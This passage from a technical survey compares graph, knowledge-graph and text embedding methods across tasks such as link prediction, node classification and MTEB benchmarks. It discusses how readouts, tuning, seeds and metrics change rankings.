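Khosla and colleagues tested nine methods on 11 graphs, five undirected and six directed. For link prediction, they trained vectors on half of the edges and mixed hidden edges with an equal number of node pairs that had no edge. They ranked the pairs by dot product and reported the AUROC. For node classification, they trained logistic regression on the vectors and reported F1 scores averaged over five splits.

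VERSE did better on links and DeepWalk did better on labels in all four undirected graphs that had labels:

| Graph | DeepWalk, links (AUROC) | VERSE, links (AUROC) | DeepWalk, labels (micro-F1, %) | VERSE, labels (micro-F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 0.527 | 0.878 | 42.2 | 35.5 |
| Flickr | 0.772 | 0.918 | 42.2 | 35.7 |
| YouTube | 0.586 | 0.884 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Reddit | 0.897 | 0.973 | 94.4 | 92.9 |

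On BlogCatalog, Perozzi and colleagues' network of bloggers, one method predicted the bloggers' topics well but predicted who was connected to whom barely better than chance.

The table compares methods rather than fixed sets of vectors. Link prediction requires hiding edges before training, whereas node classification can use the whole graph, so DeepWalk's scores in the two columns come from separate training runs. The results show that the better method depends on the task, but they are weaker evidence about any single set of vectors.

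For directed graphs, Khosla and colleagues varied the pairs without an edge, known as negatives. In one version the negatives were random pairs. In another, they took true edges and reversed them wherever the reverse was not also an edge, so that a method had to tell which paper cited which. These are the results for Cora, a network of about 23,000 computer science papers with 70 labels:

| Method | Random negatives (AUROC) | Half reversed edges (AUROC) | Reversed edges (AUROC) | Labels (micro-F1, %) |
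|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.836 | 0.669 | 0.532 | 65.0 |
| HOPE | 0.784 | 0.734 | 0.718 | 26.2 |
| APP | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 64.6 |

DeepWalk does better than HOPE with random negatives and worse with reversed edges, so the ranking changes within link prediction as well as between tasks. DeepWalk uses one vector per node, so the dot product gives an edge and its reverse the same score. If every negative were a reversed positive, the positives and negatives would have identical scores and the AUROC would be 0.5. DeepWalk's AUROC is 0.032 above that, presumably because some citations run both ways and the test had to use other negatives for them.

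The third method, APP, defines neighbours by personalized PageRank, as VERSE does, but keeps separate source and context vectors, as HOPE does. On Cora it predicts edge direction far better than DeepWalk and labels almost as well, so one embedding can do well at both tasks. But on BlogCatalog, APP's micro-F1 is only 20.6, against 35.5 for VERSE. Since both methods define neighbours in the same way, the definition can't be the only thing that determines how well an embedding classifies nodes.

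### When a vote among neighbours is enough

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share labels. Friends often have the same interests, and papers mostly cite work in their own field. This is why an embedding trained only on edges can predict labels at all.

Khosla and colleagues measured homophily with a simple rule that uses no embedding. The rule gives each node the most frequent labels among its direct neighbours in the training set. It assigns as many labels as the node actually has, a number a real user wouldn't know. If the neighbours have too few labels, it fills the gap with random ones.

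On Cora, this vote reached a micro-F1 of 72.0, and the best embedding reached 69.6. The vote probably did better because it uses the labels of the papers that a paper cites or is cited by. A classifier trained on embeddings doesn't have those labels when it makes a prediction. It has only the vector, which has 128 entries in this study, and must separate 70 fields using weighted sums of those entries. If linked papers usually share a label, compressing the neighbourhood into a vector hurts accuracy more than it helps.

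The vote does worse where direct neighbours are a poor guide to a node's label. On BlogCatalog it scored 32.7, almost ten points below DeepWalk. Khosla and colleagues observe that DeepWalk and node2vec, a variant with biased walks, do especially well on graphs of this kind because their longer walks also reach more distant nodes. On Reddit, the vote scored 93.3 and the best embedding 94.5. Homophily there is so strong that good and mediocre embeddings barely differ in their scores.

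Labels can also have little to do with how close nodes are in the graph. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (Jin, Heimann and colleagues, 2021) studies labels that describe a node's role, such as being the centre of a star or a bridge between groups. Two nodes can play the same role in distant parts of a graph, so embeddings that put linked nodes close together aren't designed to capture it. Other methods give similar vectors to nodes with similar patterns of connections, anywhere in the graph. "Node classification" therefore covers tasks that call for quite different embeddings. Jin and colleagues tested 11 methods on 35 datasets and found that the best method depended on the metric, the definition of the labels, the classifier and the measure of similarity between vectors. A simple list of the number of connections each of a node's neighbours has was a strong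 baseline.

### What a link prediction score measures

Some link prediction tests are easy because their negatives are random node pairs. A node with many neighbours appears in many edges but is no more likely than any other node to appear in a random pair, so a method can partly separate edges from random pairs using only each node's number of neighbours. Mara and colleagues included a rule that does this, called preferential attachment, which multiplies the two nodes' numbers of neighbours. On BlogCatalog its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.956 for VERSE and 0.943 for DeepWalk.

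These scores also show how much the readout matters, since DeepWalk got only 0.527 on the same graph in the study by Khosla and colleagues. For DeepWalk, Mara and colleagues combined each pair's vectors into one and trained a logistic regression on the result, instead of using dot products. They also trained on 80% of the edges instead of 50%, but in their experiments that change raised the average AUROC by only about 2%. Most of DeepWalk's improvement therefore probably comes from the trained classifier, which can find links that the dot product misses, as in the four-point example.

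Gurukar, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *Network Representation Learning*, compared the classifier and dot-product readouts for 12 methods on 15 graphs. The classifier did significantly better for every method except VERSE and Watch Your Step. The VERSE result fits its design, since it already trains the dot products of its output vectors. NetMF rose from tenth place under the dot product to third under the classifier. Gurukar and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the classifier to decide which embedding is better. That makes sense for users who can train a classifier, but someone who needs to search millions of nodes quickly by dot product has good reason to care about the dot-product ranking.

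A fixed readout can be misleading, as an extreme case in Khosla and colleagues' results shows. LINE-1, which trains only on direct edges, had an AUROC of 0.007 on a graph of Twitter followers with random negatives. The dot product ranked nearly every true edge below the non-edges, so the embeddings did contain the information needed to separate them. Negating the dot product would have raised the AUROC to 0.993, higher than any method in the table.

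With a classifier, the result still depends on how one combines the two vectors. Mara and colleagues tried averaging them, multiplying them entry by entry, and taking absolute or squared differences. The best and worst choices differed by 0.144 in AUROC on average. When the vectors are averaged, logistic regression adds a score for one node to a score for the other, so it can capture how popular each node is but not whether the two belong together. PRUNE, a method for which averaging worked best, had nearly the same AUROC as preferential attachment on six of the seven graphs, which suggests that its classifier had learned little besides popularity.

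Simple features of a node pair can predict links as well as learned embeddings do. Mara and colleagues trained a logistic regression on five such features, including the number of common neighbours and preferential attachment. Its average AUROC was 0.963, which only one of the 17 embedding methods equalled. VERSE averaged 0.959 and DeepWalk 0.945.

Whether embeddings or simple rules predict links better can even depend on how researchers choose the edges they hide for testing. Most studies hide random edges, although people who predict links usually want to know about future ones. Mara and colleagues compared hiding random edges with hiding the most recent 20%, though on only two graphs with dated edges. Embeddings did better when the hidden edges were random, and simple rules did better when they were the most recent.

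### The classifier and the metric in node classification

The choice of classifier can reverse a ranking of embeddings in node classification too. In *A Process for the Evaluation of Node Embedding Methods*, Martin and Riebeling (2020) tested four methods, including node2vec and GraRep, with two classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote). On BlogCatalog, node2vec had a slightly higher micro-F1 than GraRep with logistic regression (0.354 to 0.342) but a much lower one with the random forest (0.088 to 0.244). Always guessing the most common label would have scored 0.090, so node2vec's vectors appeared to be worthless with the random forest.

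One explanation is that a decision tree usually uses one entry of the vector at a time, whereas logistic regression adds up many entries. If a method spreads information about a topic thinly over all its entries, a tree will have difficulty using it. Logistic regression did better with both methods here, so it is the better choice for either, but the size of the change shows that a score depends heavily on the classifier as well as the embedding.

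Even with the same classifier, the choice of metric can change which embedding scores higher. Micro-F1 pools all decisions, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In Khosla and colleagues' tests on the Cora citation network, GraphSAGE, which builds a node's vector from those of its neighbours, had a higher micro-F1 than DeepWalk (67.1 against 65.0) but a much lower macro-F1 (44.8 against 51.5). GraphSAGE would therefore be the better choice for classifying many papers with as few mistakes as possible, and DeepWalk for finding papers in small fields.

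### Would better tuning remove the reversals?

Careless testing might explain the reversals. Researchers often tune their own method and run the others on default settings, and published scores for the same method differ widely. Gurukar and colleagues cite two papers that report macro-F1 scores of 21.1 and 27.3 for DeepWalk on the same data, with the same share of labels for training. If every method had its best possible settings, one might do best on every task.

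Tuning can make a large difference. Laplacian Eigenmaps, an older method that places linked nodes close together, had a macro-F1 of 3.9 on BlogCatalog when Gurukar and colleagues ran logistic regression with default settings. Tuning the classifier raised the score to 29.2 without changing the embedding method. The penalty on large weights probably caused the low score, since the method produces vectors with very small entries.

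HOPE's poor result on Cora may have a similar cause. Its macro-F1 there was only 1.2% across 70 labels, so the classifier must have ignored almost all of them. Gurukar and colleagues didn't test Cora, but both studies tested another citation network, CoCit. Khosla and colleagues reported a micro-F1 of 16.7 for HOPE and 41.9 for DeepWalk. With tuning, Gurukar and colleagues got 44.6 and 46.3. Since the gap on CoCit shrank from 25 points to less than two, it would be unwise to read much into the size of the gap on Cora.

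The reversal between DeepWalk and VERSE is better supported. Gurukar and colleagues tuned both the embedding methods and the classifiers, and on BlogCatalog VERSE still did better than DeepWalk at link prediction (an AUROC of 97.3% against 94.3%) and worse at node classification (a micro-F1 of 35.5 against 41.5). The difference in link prediction is far smaller than in Khosla and colleagues' study, while the difference in node classification is almost the same. Nine of the 12 graphs with results for both tasks showed the same pattern, although some of the margins are tiny. VERSE did better at both tasks on one graph and worse at both on two.

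After tuning, Laplacian Eigenmaps had the lowest AUROC of all 12 methods for link prediction on BlogCatalog, but the highest micro-F1 for node classification. The methods with the best average scores across graphs also differed between the two tasks. Better tuning makes many of the gaps smaller, but in this study it didn't produce a method that was best at both tasks. Mara and colleagues found that tuning the embedding methods usually changed link prediction scores only slightly, with gains of up to 5% in about one case in 12.

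Gurukar and colleagues report each method's best result on each task, so a method's settings can differ between node classification and link prediction. That is a fair way to choose a method for one task. But someone who wants to compute vectors once and use them for everything needs to know how one setting performs on both tasks, and tuning for each task separately may well hide conflicts between them.

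Rankings also reverse between other pairs of tasks. *Systematic comparison of graph embedding methods in practical tasks* (Zhang, Yang and Radicchi, 2021) compares 11 methods on link prediction and greedy routing, in which a packet always moves to the neighbour whose vector is closest to that of the destination. A method based on dividing the graph into communities was the best at predicting links and the worst at routing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods like this one preserve the graph's local structure by sacrificing its overall layout, which is needed to route packets across the whole network.

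### Graph neural networks

Most of the methods in these comparisons, which date from 2019 to 2021, learn a separate vector for every node. Graph neural networks learn a function that computes a node's vector by combining information from its neighbours. Khosla and colleagues trained one without labels, a version of GraphSAGE that averages neighbours' vectors. On BlogCatalog, it showed the same pattern as VERSE, doing better than DeepWalk on links (0.661 against 0.527) but much worse on labels (26.8 against 42.2). On Cora, however, it was the best embedding for both labels and links with random negatives.

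Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share labels, probably explains the difference. Averaging over neighbours makes the vectors of linked nodes more alike. This helps with both tasks on homophilous graphs such as Cora, but it can blur useful distinctions on other graphs. Whether the two tasks conflict therefore depends on the graph as well as the method.

A graph neural network trained on the labels of one task produces vectors for that task, and nobody expects them to be the best for another. But developers train graph foundation models on many graphs so that others can reuse them for many tasks, so it matters again whether node classification and link prediction favour different embeddings. None of these studies tested such models, so they don't show whether the rankings differ for them too. Their results suggest testing one frozen set of vectors on both tasks, with several readouts,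 more than one kind of negative example, and the simple rules as baselines.

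## Similarity, relatedness and links in knowledge graphs

The methods compared so far treat every edge alike, but a knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Berlin, *located in*, Germany) or (Germany, *head of government*, Angela Merkel). Some people embed such a graph to predict missing links, such as the answer to (Germany, *capital*, ?). Others want vectors for cities, companies or films to use as data in a task outside the graph, such as predicting house prices. In *Knowledge graph embedding for data mining vs. knowledge graph embedding*, Portisch, Heist and Paulheim (2022) describe these two groups as research communities that rarely cite each other and use separate benchmarks, and test each community's methods on the other's tasks.

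The results depend largely on which entities a method places close together. Berlin and Paris are similar because both are capital cities, and much of what is true of one is true of the other. Berlin and Angela Merkel are related, because Berlin is the capital of the country she governed, but they are not similar. Someone reading about Merkel may well want a link to Berlin, but a program that fills in Germany's head of government should consider only people.

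### How TransE and RDF2vec place entities

TransE, a link prediction method from 2013, gives every entity and every relation a vector, and tries to make the head's vector plus the relation's vector equal the tail's:

$$h + r \approx t$$

To answer (Germany, *capital*, ?), it adds the vectors for "Germany" and "capital" and ranks all entities by their distance from the sum. Training compares each true triple with a corrupted one, in which a random entity replaces the head or the tail. The loss for such a pair is

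$$\big[\gamma + d(h+r,\,t) - d(h'+r,\,t')\big]_+$$

where $d$ is the distance, $h'$ and $t'$ belong to the corrupted triple, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Once the true triple fits better than the corrupted one by the margin $\gamma$, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone. True triples therefore don't have to fit exactly. RotatE, a later method, replaces the addition with a rotation. It treats an entity's vector as a list of points in the plane, and each relation turns each point by a fixed angle.

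RDF2vec applies skip-gram to random walks, as DeepWalk does, but its walks record the relations as well as the entities. One walk in an example from Portisch and colleagues runs "Mannheim, *located in*, Germany, *capital*, Berlin". With a window of two items on either side, these are the most common neighbours of three entities in the example:

| Entity | Two before | One before | One after | Two after |
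|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | *capital* | *located in* | France |
| Berlin | Germany | *capital* | *located in* | Germany |
| Angela Merkel | Germany | *head of government* | none | none |

Berlin shares *capital* and *located in* with Paris, and it shares Germany with Merkel. Training therefore pulls Berlin's vector towards both of theirs, so the distance between two vectors reflects both similarity and relatedness. The standard version ignores the order of the neighbours, while an order-aware variant learns to predict each position separately.

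### Similarity as a by-product of predicting links

Nothing in TransE's loss mentions similarity, but Portisch and colleagues show that fitting the triples well produces some of it anyway. Write $\eta$ for the error on a triple, meaning the vector that separates $h + r$ from the true tail. France and Belgium are both part of the EU, so

$$t = h_1 + r + \eta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad t = h_2 + r + \eta_2$$

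where $h_1$ is France, $h_2$ is Belgium, $r$ is *part of* and $t$ is the EU. Subtracting one equation from the other removes both $t$ and $r$:

$$h_1 - h_2 = \eta_2 - \eta_1$$

The length of a difference is at most the sum of the two lengths. If $\eta_{\max}$ is the length of the largest error on any triple, then

$$\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert \le \lVert \eta_1 \rVert + \lVert \eta_2 \rVert \le 2\,\eta_{\max}$$

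Two entities with the same relation to the same object are therefore at most twice the largest error apart. If the error is 0.1 for France's link to the EU and 0.2 for Belgium's, the two countries are at most 0.3 apart.

The argument extends to longer chains, with a weaker bound. Berlin is located in Germany and Paris in France, and both countries are part of the EU. Four errors enter the sum, so Berlin and Paris are at most $4\,\eta_{\max}$ apart. No such bound holds for Berlin and Merkel. Both are tails of triples that start from Germany, but the relations differ, so apart from the errors, their difference equals the vector for *capital* minus the vector for *head of government*. Nothing in TransE makes this difference small.

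The bound is only useful if the errors are small compared with the usual distance between entities, and TransE can't reduce every error to zero. With no errors, France and Belgium would have the same vector, and adding *capital* to it would have to give both Paris and Brussels. To predict links well, TransE has to keep apart some of the entities that would be close together if the errors in the bound were small.

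Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023), in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, measured how well the embeddings produced by link prediction methods reflect similarity between entities. They defined the similarity of two entities as the fraction of their distinct statements that they have in common. Suppose Bob and Julie both play the guitar, but live in different cities and each have one friend, who is not the same person. They share one of five distinct statements, so their similarity is 0.2. For each entity, they compared the ten most similar entities by this measure with the ten whose embeddings were nearest by cosine similarity, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1, with extra weight on the top ranks.

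TransE's average overlap was 0.178 on FB15k-237, a graph of about 14,500 entities, and 0.301 on another graph, YAGO4-19K. Random lists would score below 0.001, so the overlap isn't due to chance, but most of the nearest vectors still don't belong to the most similar entities. A good link prediction score also doesn't guarantee a large overlap. Link prediction is scored here by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. On YAGO4-19K, the link prediction methods TuckER and BoxE had almost the same MRR (0.897 and 0.895), but their overlaps were 0.461 and 0.146.

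### Both families on both kinds of task

Portisch and colleagues trained vectors on DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and used them as input to several standard learning algorithms for tasks outside the graph. They report the best result for each embedding method.

For link prediction, they used two standard test graphs, including FB15k, an extract from the knowledge graph Freebase. RDF2vec has no relation vectors suited to this task, so they made some. For *capital*, they subtracted the head's vector from the tail's in every known example and averaged the differences, as is done for word analogies. They could then add this average to a head's vector, as TransE does with its relation vectors.

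| Task | Score | RDF2vec | Order-aware RDF2vec | TransE | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting links in FB15k | Hits@10, filtered | 40.5% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 88.4% |
| Classifying cities | Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.837 | 0.752 | 0.581 |
| Separating cities from countries | Accuracy | 0.696 | 0.760 | 0.979 | 0.691 |
| Ranking entities by relatedness | Kendall's tau | 0.504 | 0.779 | −0.081 | −0.039 |

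The TransE scores in the last three rows are for TransE-L2, the version that uses ordinary straight-line distance.

RotatE is far ahead at predicting links but far behind at classifying cities. "Filtered" means the score ignores other correct answers to the same question, so a method isn't penalised for ranking them highly. Filtering affects the comparison of TransE and plain RDF2vec, because without it RDF2vec is slightly ahead, by 35.3% to 34.9%.

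RDF2vec's low link score could be due to the improvised readout, since a trained classifier raised DeepWalk's link scores so much. Portisch and colleagues also tried a trained readout, a neural network that predicts the tail's vector from the head and the relation. It raised plain RDF2vec's score only from 40.5% to 41.8%, and it lowered the order-aware version's score from 56.5% to 37.4%. A different readout might still do better, but training one doesn't reliably help.

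The city task is to predict whether the quality of life in each of 212 cities is high, medium or low. Half of the cities are rated medium, so always guessing "medium" would score 0.5, and RotatE's 0.581 is not much better. The sample is also small, so the gap between the two versions of RDF2vec amounts to about six cities.

In the clustering task, an algorithm divides 8,838 cities and 2,344 countries into two groups without labels. TransE does this almost perfectly. Plain RDF2vec scores below the 0.790 that it would get by calling everything a city. Portisch and colleagues explain that RDF2vec may place a city close to its own country because the two are related, so they end up in the same group. This matters less when all the entities are of one kind, as in the city classification task. Related entities are then often similar too, and RDF2vec seems to capture finer differences between them.

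For the relatedness task, people had ranked 20 candidates for each of 20 entities by how closely they were related to it. Kendall's tau compares each method's ranking with theirs, and is 1 if the two agree completely and about 0 if there is no connection. No link prediction method scored above 0.147. The reason can be seen with Steve Jobs and Apple, which both have an edge to the iPhone in DBpedia, but through different relations, *known for* and *product*. RDF2vec moves their vectors closer because they share this neighbour, while the link prediction method TransE does not.

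The entities closest to Angela Merkel show the difference. In TransE-L2, they include the earlier German chancellors Schröder, Kohl, Adenauer and Schmidt. In RDF2vec, they include Germany's president during part of her time in office, but also Berlin, Germany and the German language. This variety is a drawback in link prediction. When RDF2vec is used to predict which instrument Gil Scott-Heron plays, the results include the electric guitar, but also "guitarist" and Jimmy Page.

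However, a method can improve at capturing both relatedness and similarity. The order-aware version of RDF2vec did better than the plain one at relatedness and at separating cities from countries, apparently because it takes account of the order of neighbours.

### Different graphs and borrowed scores

The table shows less about individual methods than it seems to, because the link scores and the other scores come from different graphs. RotatE's link score comes from vectors trained on FB15k, while its poor result on cities comes from vectors trained on DBpedia. The link scores for TransE and RotatE are also taken from earlier papers by researchers who had good reason to tune their own method, whereas Portisch and colleagues trained the DBpedia vectors with a software package's recommended settings.

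RotatE's results on DBpedia look like a failure of training. The entities closest to Merkel in that space include a part of the brainstem and an archbishop of Athens. In theory, RotatE should be no worse than TransE here, because turning two points by the same angle leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the bound of $2\,\eta_{\max}$ also holds for RotatE. Neighbours this strange suggest that the errors were large, and such vectors would probably have predicted DBpedia's links badly too.

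RotatE can also do well at classification. Lefebvre and Varoquaux (2025), in *Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning*, reproduce results from a 2024 benchmark by Ruffinelli and Gemulla in which a version of RotatE was the best embedding method for classifying the entities of FB15k-237, with an F1 of 0.890. Rotations therefore don't in themselves make the vectors unsuitable for classification. However, that version used a different training procedure, so its score doesn't show what ordinary link training achieves. On the same graph, the ComplEx method was better at predicting numerical properties.

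FB15k is an easy test because many of its relations are inverses of each other, so a method can often find the answer by reversing a fact it saw in training. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) also describes earlier findings that entities with many edges are over-represented among the test questions in FB15k and other standard graphs. As a result, a method that learns only a few entities well can still score highly.

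Comparing methods on a single graph avoids the first of these problems. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) reports a link prediction Hits@10 of 0.177 for word2vec, from the skip-gram family, and 0.368 for the best link prediction method on a graph of scholarly publications. This supports the view that skip-gram vectors are weaker at predicting links, but it does not show whether methods that predict links better do worse on other tasks.

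### Links and downstream tables from the same graphs

Lefebvre and Varoquaux provide better evidence on that question. They used seven large knowledge graphs, the biggest with 91 million entities, though five of the seven are versions of one graph, YAGO. Each of their 46 downstream tasks uses a table whose rows describe entities, such as cities or films, and the aim is to predict one property of each entity. They looked up the entities' vectors and used them as inputs to an ensemble of decision trees to predict properties such as house prices, film revenues and the language of a philosopher.

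They also introduced SEPAL, which first trains an ordinary link prediction model on only the best-connected entities. In most of their experiments that model is DistMult, which multiplies the head and relation vectors entry by entry and compares the result with the tail vector. SEPAL then computes vectors for the remaining entities without using corrupted triples. It repeatedly moves each entity's vector towards the vectors predicted from its neighbours and relations, and rescales the result to length 1.

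On four real-world tables, SEPAL had the best average results for each of the seven graphs. It was not the best at predicting links. Its average MRR was 0.541, against 0.617 for PyTorch-BigGraph, a system for training on very large graphs that also used DistMult here. That difference is not statistically significant across the seven graphs, but on some of them it is large:

| Freebase | SEPAL | PyTorch-BigGraph |
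|---|---|---|
| Predicting links (MRR) | 0.538 | 0.739 |
| House prices (normalised score) | 0.868 | 0.513 |
| Film revenues (normalised score) | 0.880 | 0.723 |

A normalised score of 1 means the best result that any method reached on that table with any graph.

Similarly, adding SEPAL improved DistMult's downstream results, but on YAGO3, the only graph with link scores for both, it lowered the MRR from 0.805 to 0.650. Lefebvre and Varoquaux attribute this to the corrupted triples. Pushing false triples away helps link prediction, which requires telling true triples from false ones. But a table needs vectors from which one can recover the facts about an entity, and doing so may make the true triples fit less well. This is plausible, but SEPAL differs from DistMult in other ways too, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

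Tuning may account for part of SEPAL's lead. Lefebvre and Varoquaux tuned SEPAL and plain DistMult, but ran PyTorch-BigGraph with its developers' settings for graphs of similar size. SEPAL's best settings also differed between the tasks. Including every type of relation among the entities trained first worked better for links, while choosing the most densely connected entities worked better for tables.

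One of their analyses avoids this last difficulty by comparing models that have the same settings for both tasks. Link scores and downstream scores were only weakly correlated, with an $R^2$ of about 0.1, so link scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in downstream performance. This is a rough estimate, because it comes from only the four tables, out of 46, that they had set aside for tuning. By this estimate, choosing an embedding for a table by its link score is only slightly better than choosing at random.

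FastRP, a very simple method that ignores relation names, also did better on the tables than most methods designed for knowledge graphs. In the experiments by Portisch and colleagues, node2vec, which ignores relation names too, was competitive with RDF2vec at classification. Knowing which entities are nearby in the graph seems to be enough to predict many properties of a city or a film. But a link prediction question names a relation, so a method that can't distinguish *capital* from *head of government* is at a disadvantage.

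Link prediction can still be a useful training task. *Inductive Entity Representations from Text via Link Prediction* (2020) trains a model to predict links using entity vectors computed from written descriptions. Without further training, these vectors were also useful for entity classification and information retrieval. The descriptions contain facts that may be missing from the graph, so the text probably explains part of this result.

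### Equal link scores, different neighbours

Even the same method with the same settings can produce quite different vectors, because training involves random choices, such as the initial vectors, the order of the triples and the corrupted triples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (*Link Prediction or Perdition*, 2026) trained seven link prediction models on three graphs with five seeds each and compared the runs.

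On FB15k-237, RotatE's MRR was 0.288, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs. But two runs shared an average of only 4.3 of their ten highest-ranked answers to a question. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs. All five runs had the same top ten answers for 54 of the 40,932 questions.

This is possible because the MRR depends only on the rank of the known right answer, so the other nine places in the top ten can change completely without affecting it. Those places matter to anyone who uses the model to extend a graph, since the new facts would come from them. If a biologist tests the top ten candidate treatments for a disease, the choice of seed may determine which drugs get tested.

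The vectors also varied between runs. For DistMult on FB15k-237, two runs shared on average 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours, again with almost the same MRR. A list of nearest neighbours from a single run, like the ones for Merkel, therefore depends partly on chance.

TransE was the most stable model, with nearly eight of ten predictions in common between runs. RotatE on WN18RR, a graph of words, had only 2.3 in common, but its MRR also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.039, so this isn't an example of runs with equal scores making different predictions. Changing any one source of randomness caused about as much disagreement as changing all of them. On WN18RR, running the same seed on a different graphics card also caused about as much.

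Choosing the model with the best link prediction score doesn't ensure stable results. The worst settings tended to be unstable, but the best were not consistently more stable than average ones. Combining answers from several runs by voting made the predictions more consistent, but it requires training the model several times. Voting can't be applied to nearest neighbours in the same way, because each run has its own embedding space.

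Méroué and colleagues didn't train classifiers on the vectors from different runs, so it is unclear whether accuracy on downstream tasks varies as much as the neighbours do. Accuracy can stay the same when neighbours change. In the four-point example, stretching one coordinate changed which points were close together but didn't affect an unpenalised linear probe. But a system that recommends the films nearest to the last one someone watched depends directly on those distances, so its recommendations could change whenever someone retrains the embedding.

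## Whether a representation can be good in general

Although different tasks favour different embeddings, developers publish leaderboards that rank embedding models by a single number. The case for this rests on three claims: models that do well on one task tend to do well on others; some general quality, perhaps due to better training data or a larger network, explains this pattern; and an average over many tasks measures that quality, so it can guide people whose task isn't on the leaderboard.

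A simple formula makes the argument easier to test. Let $g_m$ be the general quality of model $m$, and write its score on task $t$ as

$$s_{mt} = a_t + b_t\,g_m + e_{mt}$$

Here $a_t$ is how easy the task is, $b_t$ is how strongly it depends on general quality, and $e_{mt}$ is whatever is specific to that model on that task. If the specific parts are independent, they largely cancel in an average over many tasks. But someone choosing between models $m$ and $n$ for one task needs to know the difference

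$$s_{mt} - s_{nt} = b_t\,(g_m - g_n) + (e_{mt} - e_{nt})$$

If one model is much better in general, it will usually also be better on the task at hand, so choosing the model with the higher average score works. The average is of little help when the two models are about equally good in general, because the result then depends on how well each one suits the particular task.

The correlation between two tasks therefore depends on which models one compares. Suppose $b_t$ is 1 for both tasks and the specific parts have a variance of 1. The correlation is then $V/(V+1)$, where $V$ is the variance of general quality among the models. It is 0.67 if $V$ is 2, but 0.2 if $V$ is 0.25. The same two tasks can therefore correlate strongly across models that range from poor to excellent, but weakly across models that are all good.

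### Word vectors under different tests

Researchers faced this problem early with word vectors. An intrinsic test, such as checking whether words that people consider related have a high cosine similarity, is quick and doesn't require another system. But it is only useful for choosing vectors if its results predict those of extrinsic tests, which use the vectors in a downstream task.

In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) compared six methods that were trained on nearly the same Wikipedia text and represented each word with 50 numbers. One of them, CBOW, is related to skip-gram and predicts a word from its neighbours.

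| Method | Intrinsic tests (average of 14) | Finding noun phrases (F1) | Judging film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 58.6 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 53.4 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 44.2 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 43.0 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 23.1 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projections | 16.2 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

CBOW was clearly the best on the intrinsic tests, but C&W was the best at finding noun phrases, where it did significantly better than every method except TSCCA. Random projections came last in all three columns. Both results are what we would expect from the formula.

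The extrinsic results also show how little the choice of vectors can matter. A system without word vectors scored 93.78 on noun phrases, less than half a point below the best. On film reviews, counting the words in each review gave 88.90, far better than any of the embeddings. Schnabel and colleagues did not try to tune the six methods, so the table compares the tests more than the methods.

Even two intrinsic tests can rank word embedding methods differently. In one test, people tried to spot an intruder shown alongside a word and its two nearest neighbours. TSCCA did best, although its lead over CBOW and GloVe was not significant. When people instead chose which method's neighbour was most similar to a given word, TSCCA did significantly worse than CBOW.

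*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons to distrust the most popular intrinsic test, which compares cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs. The ratings often confuse similarity with relatedness. In one widely used collection, "cup" and "coffee" are rated more similar than "car" and "train", so a method scores lower if it gives "cup" and "coffee" dissimilar vectors. Most collections also have no separate tuning data, so researchers who adjust their method to improve its score are tuning it on the test itself. And words that are about equally common tend to have similar vectors regardless of meaning, which distorts their cosine similarity.

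Faruqui and colleagues recommend testing word vectors on the downstream task. They don't consider it a problem that this gives a different ranking for each task, because different vectors capture different kinds of information.

### What MTEB averages

For embeddings of whole texts, the standard leaderboard is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which *MTEB* (2022) introduced. The original version has 58 datasets of eight types. One type, bitext mining, is about matching sentences with their translations. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) lists the procedures for the other seven:

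| Type | What happens to the vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Logistic regression learns from labelled texts | Accuracy |
| Clustering | The k-means algorithm groups the texts | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Cosine similarity decides how two texts are related | Average precision |
| Reranking | A query's candidate texts are put in order | Mean average precision |
| Retrieval | A search finds a query's best matches in a collection | nDCG |
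| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Cosine similarity rates pairs of sentences | Rank correlation with people |
| Summarization | Cosine similarity compares a summary with human-written ones | Rank correlation with people |

V-measure is high when each group contains items from only one category and all the items in a category are in the same group. nDCG, the retrieval score, is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list.

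The average therefore combines results from different readouts and different targets. Stretching one coordinate of the vectors, as in the four-point example, can improve the results that depend on cosine similarity without adding information. None of the more than 30 models tested in the original study was best on every task.

*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes two averages that MTEB reports, one over all datasets and one over task types, and adds that combining different metrics makes the result less suitable for significance tests. The average over datasets gives more weight to task types with many datasets. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) warns that this average is also sensitive to redundant datasets, since near-copies are counted separately.

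*MMTEB* (2025), which extends the MTEB benchmark to many more languages, ranks models by Borda count, a voting method in which each model gets points for its place on each dataset. This stops datasets with widely spread scores from dominating the ranking, but a tiny lead on a dataset counts as much as a large one.

### An overall tie with differences underneath

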